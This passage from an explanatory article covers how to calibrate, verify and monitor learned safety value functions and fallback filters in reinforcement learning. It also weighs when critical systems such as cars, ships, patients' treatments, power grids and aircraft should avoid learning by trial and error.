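Lin and Bansal derive the formula in two ways. One uses scenario optimisation, which imposes a requirement on a random sample of cases instead of on infinitely many, and adjusts the guarantee for any sampled cases that the engineer discards. Here, the engineer discards the k failures.

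Conformal prediction instead uses fresh examples to put error bars on a predictor. Each sampled state's score is its worst-moment margin with the sign reversed, so failures score highest. A new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it scores no higher than the worst of the safe runs is at least (N − k)/(N + 1). This probability averages over possible calibration samples. The formula above also gives the confidence one can have after drawing a particular sample.

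In one test of the method, on the nine-variable, three-vehicle problem that DeepReach had tackled, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs failed. This gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the accepted states are safe. Tolerating some failures made the accepted region much larger. An earlier method, which allowed no failures in the sample, could accept 56% of the state space at a safety level of 99.999%. Lowering the level to 99.974% raised this share to 81%.

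Simulated runs can also improve the function. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the recorded margins, giving overestimates 1,000 times the weight of underestimates. In a simulated rocket landing with no-go zones, no threshold on the original network reached 99.99% safety. After retraining, the region accepted at that safety level covered 19% of the state space.

### Calibration after offline learning

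Safe Flow Q-Learning, the offline method with a gated policy described earlier, also ends with this kind of calibration. Tayal and colleagues run the learned policy from a sample of accepted states and find the highest safety value among those that led to failure. They then test thresholds from that value down to zero and keep the last one for which ε stays within the target.

The threshold rose to 0.07 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.04 for a two-legged walker. It stayed at zero in the other four tasks, which Tayal and colleagues take as evidence that the learned boundaries were already good. The size of these shifts is hard to interpret, because the method's discount shrinks safe values towards zero.

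Their theorem also needs correcting. As printed, it bounds the share of accepted states whose learned value is unsafe, a share that is zero by definition. The proof does establish the useful result, which is about states from which the learned policy actually fails.

Calibration requires the outcomes of the new policy, but the original recordings show what the behaviour policy did. Even if training is entirely offline, somebody has to run the new policy from each calibration state, in a simulator or on the real system, unless the recordings happen to contain runs of it.

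### What the probability covers

The guarantee contains two probabilities. β is the chance that an unrepresentative sample led to a false conclusion. ε is an upper bound on the share of accepted states that are unsafe, weighted by the distribution the engineer sampled from.

It therefore describes an average over starting states, and a particular accepted state may be certain to fail. The average also changes if the system visits different states in use. Suppose 0.01% of accepted states are unsafe under even sampling, and all of them lie in a layer near the boundary that makes up 1% of the region, so 1% of the states in that layer are unsafe. A racing driver who keeps pushing the car into the layer could face 100 times the stated risk whenever the fallback policy takes over.

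Sampling more heavily near the boundary helps, but the task policy may still visit the bad states in that layer disproportionately often. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions in the trials. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so their percentages do not cover an adversarial gust of wind.

### Proving safety over whole regions

Even millions of samples leave the states between them unchecked. A proof can cover those states by bounding the function over whole regions. For the braking car, the lowest value over all distances from 50 to 51 metres and speeds from 15 to 16 m/s is 50 − 16²/10 = 24.4, so every state in this box is safe. For distances from 40 to 50 metres and speeds from 15 to 25 m/s, the value ranges from −22.5 to 27.5. This box can't be classified as a whole, so the computer splits it and bounds the function on each part.

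In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check neural control barrier functions by passing upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. They also bound the network's slope, because the control barrier condition depends on how fast the function changes. If the bounds neither prove the conditions nor reveal a violation, the program splits the region of states being checked along its longest edge. Most splits occur where the function or the barrier condition is close to zero.

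On two benchmarks, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the general-purpose solver dReal took over 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. The method also verified a network with 512 hidden units in under two and a half minutes, on a problem where dReal timed out. The slowest benchmark took 36 minutes and required more than 3 million regions.

The method certified 100% of the state space on all six benchmarks, but the functions may still reject some safe states. Rejected states pass automatically, so a function that rejected every state would also score 100%.

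### Searching for a counterexample

Yang and colleagues use constraint solving to check the two conditions on the backup policy. Their networks consist of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is active) and zero otherwise. The network is linear for any fixed combination of active and inactive units. The solver uses a variable that is 0 or 1 to represent whether each unit is active, then searches for an accepted state that breaks a condition. If it shows that no such state exists, both conditions are proved. If it finds one, that state becomes a new training example.

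The networks for V have 64 hidden units, so there are up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, combinations of units switched on and off. Most cannot occur, and Yang and colleagues reduce the number further by training the network to switch the same units on for neighbouring states. They also use a faster search to remove most violations before calling the solver, which finds only one violation at a time.

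Researchers verified learned safety value functions for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The final proofs took between half a second and just over five minutes. The certified regions contained 40% to 96% of the states from which the backup policy stayed safe for 100 simulated steps. A better backup policy might stay safe from more states, so these percentages can overstate how much of the true safe set was certified. Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the certified region, sometimes to nothing.

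Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, improve the search for violations. Instead of following slopes to isolated violations, they use decision trees to locate whole boxes of states where violations are likely, then train on samples from those boxes. The solver still provides the final proof. The table compares the two searches, averaged over three training runs with a limit of 150 minutes:

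| Task | State variables | Time, slope search | Time, box search | Safe states kept, slope search | Safe states kept, box search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 min | 2 min | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 97 min | 21 min | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 139 min | 33 min | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Model race car | 4 | no proof | 29 min | none | 61.6% |
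| Robot arm | 6 | 133 min | 29 min | 49.0% | 69.9% |

The box search was faster on every task, but the times depend heavily on tuning. Yang and colleagues reported only 14 minutes for the robot arm, with a smaller certified region. Rectangular boxes fit the cart's curved boundary poorly, which is a weakness of the new method.

Clement and colleagues also searched for violations using evenly distributed random samples, as in ordinary testing. On the robot arm, this did not produce a verified function within 5,000 training rounds, whereas the box search did so in about 2,130.

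### Functions that err on the cautious side

An inaccurate function can still be safe if it never exceeds the true V. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes a lower bound on the value function over a grid, allowing for the error between grid points. An engineer can accept every state where this lower bound is at least zero. But the method needs a grid, which limits the number of state variables.

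For a neural network, an engineer could instead bound its largest overestimate and subtract that bound from every value. *ConDR* argues that a large error in one situation then enlarges the unsafe region everywhere. If the car's function is 10 metres too high in one rare situation, the car has to keep an extra 10 metres from the wall in all situations.

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) also aims for value functions that never overestimate safety. For example, its method can replace two round obstacles with one disc that covers both. This can lower the safety margin but never raise it, so it cannot make the resulting value too high. However, the system may rule out a safe route between the obstacles.

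### Where the test states come from

All these checks require information about what happens after an action. If that information comes from a model, the check shows only that the function is correct under the model's assumptions. For example, if the model assumes dry brakes, the function d − v²/10 passes any number of simulated trials and a formal proof, but on a wet road it classifies some states as safe even though the car cannot stop in time.

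Formal proofs have this problem too. For tasks with nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues fit a neural network to the equations of motion and prove safety for that network, but they acknowledge the mismatch with real robots. The safety theorem of Clement and colleagues assumes that the fitted model of the backup policy is exact throughout the certified region.

Trials on the real system avoid the modelling error but can be dangerous. A trial adds no risk if it starts from an accepted state that is safe and the fallback policy works. But if the accepted state is doomed, which is what the trials are meant to find, the system will fail whatever the controller does. If one accepted state in 1,000 is doomed, an engineer who plans 30,000 trials should expect the first failure after about 1,000.

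Starting with a high threshold and gradually lowering it reduces this risk. However, each new threshold needs its own trials, because clean results at one threshold do not prove that the next is safe. The engineer can stop before finding the boundary, but the accepted region will then be smaller.

Sometimes the engineer can instead make failure harmless, as in the brake test on an empty runway. The engineer can also paint a line 20 metres in front of the wall and treat it as the wall, so that a wrong value will usually lead to a crossed line rather than a crash. There is no similar substitute for an aircraft close to a stall.

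### Monitoring and fallback

Clement and colleagues suggest proving the second condition with a margin, so that it still holds if the model is slightly wrong. Real trials then only have to show that the model's errors stay within that margin, and ordinary safe operation can provide much of the evidence.

The cautious function d − v²/8 has such a margin for a car with brakes of 5 m/s². At 50 metres and 20 m/s, its value is zero. The model predicts that one second of full braking will bring the car to 32.5 metres and 15 m/s, where the value is 4.4. If the real car is instead at 32 metres and 16 m/s, the value is zero, so the car is still in the certified region.

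A runtime monitor can compare the predicted and observed states at every step and switch to the fallback policy when they differ too much. This can catch a worn brake or a change in the wind that the model omits. However, the monitor can only detect errors that affect the car's current motion. Like the recordings of gentle drivers, it provides no information about full braking until the car brakes hard, which may be too late on a wet road.

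Error bars that adjust during operation have a similar limitation. They widen after prediction errors, so the system may rely on a wrong prediction before they adjust. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses such error bars to track uncertainty in a control barrier function while the system learns.

Clement and colleagues tested a fallback on their model race car. Their filter allows an action if the predicted next state is in the certified region, and otherwise steers the car towards the middle of the free corridor. If the car's predicted position is already outside the region, or the car exceeds its operating limits, it brakes.

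In a physics simulator with sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, the filtered car completed all five runs without a collision. The ordinary controller collided in all five, and the backup controller alone collided in four. The physical car then drove around six obstacles on a track it had not seen.

These results show that the filter can run on a real vehicle, but five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45%. The proof assumes a corridor of constant width and a simplified model of steering, and it does not cover the emergency braking. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average, so the fallback was in control for much of the driving.

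Braking is a convenient fallback for a model car, because a stationary car on an empty track is safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback policy has to keep it flying, possibly from an unusual position close to a stall. Somebody has to check the policy in those states as well.

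## When should a critical system avoid learning by trial and error?

A critical system should avoid learning by trial and error when the harm from its failures would outweigh the effort of using recordings, simulations and checks instead. This rules out trial and error for a system that runs a power plant or treats a patient, but not for a small robot that might knock over cups. For many systems in between, engineers can learn most of the safety value function in advance and let the system learn the rest under supervision.

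### Failures that cannot be undone

A learner benefits from a failure only if it can try again. Some failures destroy the system or kill people, so the system has to learn to avoid them another way. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a failure that ends the project, the learner has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000.

A critical system should avoid learning by trial and error when failure would be disastrous, but a failure isn't reason enough just because it is permanent. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) study robot arms that can break fragile objects or knock them out of reach. A broken glass can't be restored, but the experimenter can buy another. Losing one drone can also protect hundreds of others if they share what they learn, but it would be unacceptable to sacrifice airline passengers for the same benefit.

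The argument also applies to failures after training. An aircraft whose filter learned entirely from recordings can still crash on its first flight, and that crash is as permanent as one during training. An engineer therefore has to compare methods by their total failures, in training and in service.

### Too many failures and too few attempts

Finding the boundary between safe and doomed states also takes many failures. A critical system can tolerate only a few, so it cannot find the boundary by itself. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues note that a good estimate of the value function needs many samples, which are hard to get when the system has few attempts. They list learning to complete a task safely in one or a few trials, without resets, as an open problem.

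How many failures a learner needs depends on what it already knows. As the exposure bounds showed, a learner with no prior knowledge can need a great many. Preparation helps, but Li and colleagues' robot arm, which had learned to predict failures beforehand, still had failures in 879 to 3,393 episodes per million simulated steps, depending on the task. At $5 million each, even 879 such episodes would cost $4.4 billion. Trial and error is much more practical for a system that needs only a few dozen supervised attempts to adapt.

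Any method is also harder to check when the system gets few attempts. By the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. If a system gets one attempt, as a lander on another planet does, the evidence that it is safe has to come from models and component tests, however it learned.

### Networks that forget

A network can lose what it learned from old data when it trains on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ganai and colleagues give this as a reason safety is hard to guarantee within a limited number of training steps. A certificate covers one particular network, so it doesn't carry over when an update changes that network. A car that drives safely for months collects no data about near-collisions, so its network may forget how to handle them while its ordinary driving improves.

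Experiments confirm that performance can drop when online training begins. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many methods either got worse at first or learned slowly, because exploration overrode the policy learned offline. In one test from *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), the one-legged Hopper's performance dropped sharply, recovered, and ended above its starting level after a million steps. These tests measured reward, but a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so its drop in reward probably meant more falls.

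However, an engineer can freeze the certified value function and fallback policy while the task policy keeps learning, because Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter keeps any task policy safe. Li and colleagues froze their failure predictor and recovery policy during online training, partly because they had little failure data, and found that freezing the recovery policy made exploration safer. Forgetting is therefore a strong reason not to retrain a safety value function in service, but a much weaker reason not to retrain the policy it supervises.

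### What a failure has to cost

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows when the preferred method changes. Suppose a system that learns entirely by trial and error fails 1,000 times before it works well. An engineer could instead spend $400,000 on recordings, a simulator and checks. The system then fails ten times in early service, and its excessive caution costs $600,000 in lost output over its lifetime. A third option is to spend another $100,000 on supervised online learning, which causes 20 more failures but reduces the lost output to $100,000.

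| Method | Fixed cost | Failures | Total at $50 per failure | Total at $5,000 | Total at $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | none | 1,000 | $50,000 | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Preparation, then supervised learning | $600,000 | 30 | $601,500 | $750,000 | $150.6 million |
| Preparation only | $1 million | 10 | $1,000,500 | $1.05 million | $51 million |

If one failure costs c dollars, trial and error costs 1,000c, the mixed method costs 600,000 + 30c, and preparation alone costs 1,000,000 + 10c. Trial and error is cheapest when a failure costs less than about $619, the mixed method is cheapest between $619 and $20,000, and preparation alone is cheapest above $20,000. Trial and error is therefore cheapest for the small robot, at $50 per failure, and preparation alone is cheapest for the plant, at $5 million.

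The maximum acceptable cost per failure depends heavily on how many systems will use the result. If 100 plants share a learned function, excessive caution costs $60 million, compared with $600,000 for a single plant. Supervised learning at one plant would save $50 million across all 100, so it would be worthwhile as long as each failure cost no more than about $2.5 million.

For the single plant, ten early failures account for $50 million of the $51 million. An extra check that prevents one of them is worth up to $5 million, more than the original budget for preparation. The calculation also assumes that the owner can pay for every failure and keep operating. A company with $100 million could not survive 30 failures at $5 million each, and many people would refuse to put a price on deaths.

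### The case for learning during operation

Recorded data cannot correct a network that overestimates the safety of an action nobody has taken. It is also a poor way to test a new policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that measuring a policy's true value usually requires interacting with the environment, which offline learning does not allow.

Conditions also change. If wear reduces a car's braking deceleration from 5 to 4.5 m/s², its stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 to 44.4 metres, and a frozen value function starts to accept states from which the car can't avoid a crash. The car can detect the wear during hard stops on an open road, so it can learn online without deliberately approaching danger. Updates that make the filter stricter could take effect immediately if the new safe region passes the one-step check described earlier. Updates that make it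 more lenient should wait for a fuller check, because a mistaken one could cause a crash.

Excessive caution also does harm, although people may not record it as a failure. A medical program that avoids every unfamiliar treatment may withhold one that would have saved a patient. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) notes that offline methods can be overly conservative and make too little use of their data.

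Offline learning often relies on records of failures that happened to other people. Reusing these records adds no harm, but a new aircraft design or a new drug has none. Somebody has to use it first, and refusing to learn during operation would waste that experience. This is a good reason for careful first trials, but it does not justify random exploration.

### Emergency driving

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five professional test drivers perform more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle. Their safety margin combined the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still end in a spin. Adding mirrored and shifted copies of the recordings brought the dataset to about 4.4 million samples. About 35% of the trajectories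 involved a collision.

A collision in these data meant that two rectangles, each 5 by 3 metres, overlapped. The rectangles are wider than an ordinary car, so they could overlap without the cars touching, and shifting a recording could turn a near miss into a collision. This is a practical way to collect failure data without crashing a car for each example.

They learned a safety value function with six state variables from these data, using the discounted update and expectile regression described earlier. They then trained a driving policy in simulation on a slippery road, with a limit on the expected total cost of leaving the learned safe set. All versions avoided the obstacle in ten simulated runs. The version with the learned value function also returned safely to its lane in every run, while a version that used only the present margin did so in 70% of runs.

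In the final test, Jiang and colleagues compared their policy with a conventional planner on a real car approaching an obstacle at about 15 m/s on a slippery track, with electronic stability control turned off. Their policy reduced the peak sideways speed from 1.24 to 0.67 m/s and the peak turning rate from 32.1 to 15.5 degrees per second. Its lowest learned safety value was 0.031, compared with 0.022 for the planner (the paper uses the opposite sign). The result is promising evidence of smoother control, but one comparison cannot establish a collision rate. The learned policy also satisfies its safety limit only on average, so an engineer who needs V ≥ 0 at every step would have to add a filter.

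### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, consider unsafe exploration impossible in real shipping lanes. They used about two years of recorded ship movements from the Singapore Strait. Their method gives a ship a budget for future costs, where coming within 555 metres of another ship costs 1. An action is allowed if the lowest expected future cost after taking it, Q_C(s, a), is no more than the remaining budget δ. After each step, the budget becomes

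δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a))/γ,

where V_C(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state s′.

Suppose a ship's budget is 1, γ is close to 1, and an action has no immediate cost. The action is equally likely to lead to a state where two close encounters are unavoidable or to one where none are. Its expected cost is 1, so the method allows it. If the ship reaches the first state, the formula raises its budget to 2, because otherwise no action would be allowed. If it reaches the second, the budget falls to 0. The average budget is still 1, so the method limits the expected cost, but an individual ship can exceed its original budget. That is reasonable when the cost counts close encounters, but it makes the method unsuitable for preventing collisions.

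They tested the method in a simulator, in the most congested fifth of the recorded situations:

| Controller | Runs with a close encounter | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% |
| Budget method | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS, an earlier method | 23% | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

The budget method has the best balance of the learned controllers. But its improvement over the captains is small given the standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for 300 simulated runs. The captains also always reached their goals. The other ships in the simulation replayed their recorded routes without reacting, whereas a real captain might turn to avoid the learned controller or turn into its path.

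### Patients

The idea of doomed states also applies to hospital care. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) rejects exploration on patients as untenable and looks only for treatments to avoid, because the available records are not enough to identify the best treatment. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates these risks for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its training data came from 4,014 patients who survived and 627 who died.

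The learner caused none of those deaths, but the records do not show which of them were avoidable. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of death in the sickest patients from 50% to 40%, and doctors give it only to them. If 10% of the other patients die, the records show a death rate of 40% with the drug and 10% without it. A learner that cannot see how sick the patients were would wrongly avoid the drug. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that cautious offline algorithms cannot correct this kind of error, so their caution does not certify clinical safety.

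Testing a new treatment policy on old records is also difficult. Importance sampling, a common method, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatments the new policy would have been likely to choose. If treatment involves ten decisions and doctors' choices matched the new policy's half the time at each one, only one patient in 1,024 has a fully matching record, or about six of the 6,188 patients in the sepsis data. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) found importance sampling unreliable for its sparse data, so it tested its policy for weaning patients off heart-support devices in a digital twin, a learned simulation of the patient.

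Retrospective tests are still common. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on one hospital database and validated it on another. This tests whether the policy transfers but not whether it helps patients, which a randomised trial can test. According to Epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025), a trial with 149 adults at three medical centres found an AI system for insulin dosing non-inferior to senior specialists, meaning it was not worse than them by more than a preset margin. AJMC (2025) cautions that the trial was short and took place only in Chinese hospitals.

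Doctors can also keep control while such a system is in use. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* describes a program that learned insulin dosing with conservative reinforcement learning. The program suggests doses after heart surgery, and physicians decide whether to follow them.

### Power grids

A learner that experiments on a live grid could cut power to thousands of customers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025) describes such experiments as often impractical for reasons of cost, safety and law, and presents a method that learns from an existing controller's data instead. Grid engineers have an advantage over doctors because they know the equations that govern power flow.

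*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds a shield that simulates each action a learned policy proposes. The policy can change without invalidating the shield, as with the other separate filters.

However, the simulation has to be fast and accurate. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* criticises most existing shields for using either a simplified model called DC power flow or calculations too slow for real-time control. DC power flow assumes constant voltage, so a shield that relies on it can approve an action that overloads no line but causes a dangerous voltage drop.

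### What aviation regulators ask for

According to NASA slides from 2021, the first AI guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was aimed at supervised, offline learning. Supervised learning trains a network on examples with known answers. Offline here means that training ends before the system enters service, so inspectors can examine the same network that will fly.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning and that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*,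 links it to the European Union's legal requirements for high-risk AI.

A manufacturer could fit a frozen safety value function into this kind of process more easily than one that keeps learning in flight. The manufacturer can document the frozen function's training data, test the finished network and show how the pilot stays in control. If the function keeps changing, that evidence describes an earlier version. The proposal is a framework for assurance, though, and a result such as 30,000 trials without a failure would be only part of the case for approval.

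### Learning in stages

The usual compromise is to start with recorded data, move to simulation, check the result, and then allow limited operation under supervision. Ganai and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that followed a similar sequence. In simulation, it learned several ways to reach a target. In a laboratory, it learned which worked best, and the experimenters calculated a statistical guarantee for how well this choice would carry over to new environments. The robot entered ordinary indoor spaces only after these steps.

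In medicine, Zhao recommends "silent deployment" before a program influences care. The program makes recommendations for current patients, but nobody acts on them. This exposes missing data and strange suggestions without risk to patients, though it cannot show what would have happened if doctors had followed the advice. Limited decision support and controlled trials come next. After launch, Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes and how often clinicians override the program, with a review or rollback if conditions change substantially.

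*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that fine-tuning a system online after offline training is "not a loophole around safety", because the system must meet online safety requirements as soon as it starts collecting new data.

Li and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence about failures in this final stage. They first trained a robot arm on demonstrations of the task, recovery from danger and failures. During online learning, a recovery policy took over when the risk was too high, as in Recovery RL. Unlike Recovery RL, their system estimated that risk with a world model that predicted the next few steps. In four simulated tasks, this reduced episodes with failures by 43.6% on average, compared with the same kind of training without protection. Replacing the world model with a simpler safety critic increased failures in every task, including by 92% in a football task where the ball kept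 rolling.

An experiment on a real robot arm used 50 training episodes for each of three tasks. Failures fell by 73.1% on average, and task performance improved by 11.3%. The comparison counted state-action pairs in which the robot was failing, so one long failure could count several times. It also left out the failures that people deliberately caused to train the world model, which took 10 to 20 minutes of remote control per task. Those failures had minor consequences because the experimenters could choose the objects and put them back. In a chemical plant, deliberately causing failures would create the danger that the training is meant to avoid.

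Before the supervised stage begins, an engineer can decide how many failures should end it. In the cost comparison above, supervised learning saves $500,000 in lost output and costs $100,000 to run, so failures can cost up to $400,000 in total before the stage loses money. If each failure costs $5,000, the engineer should stop after 80 at the latest, but a single $5 million failure would cost more than the stage could save.
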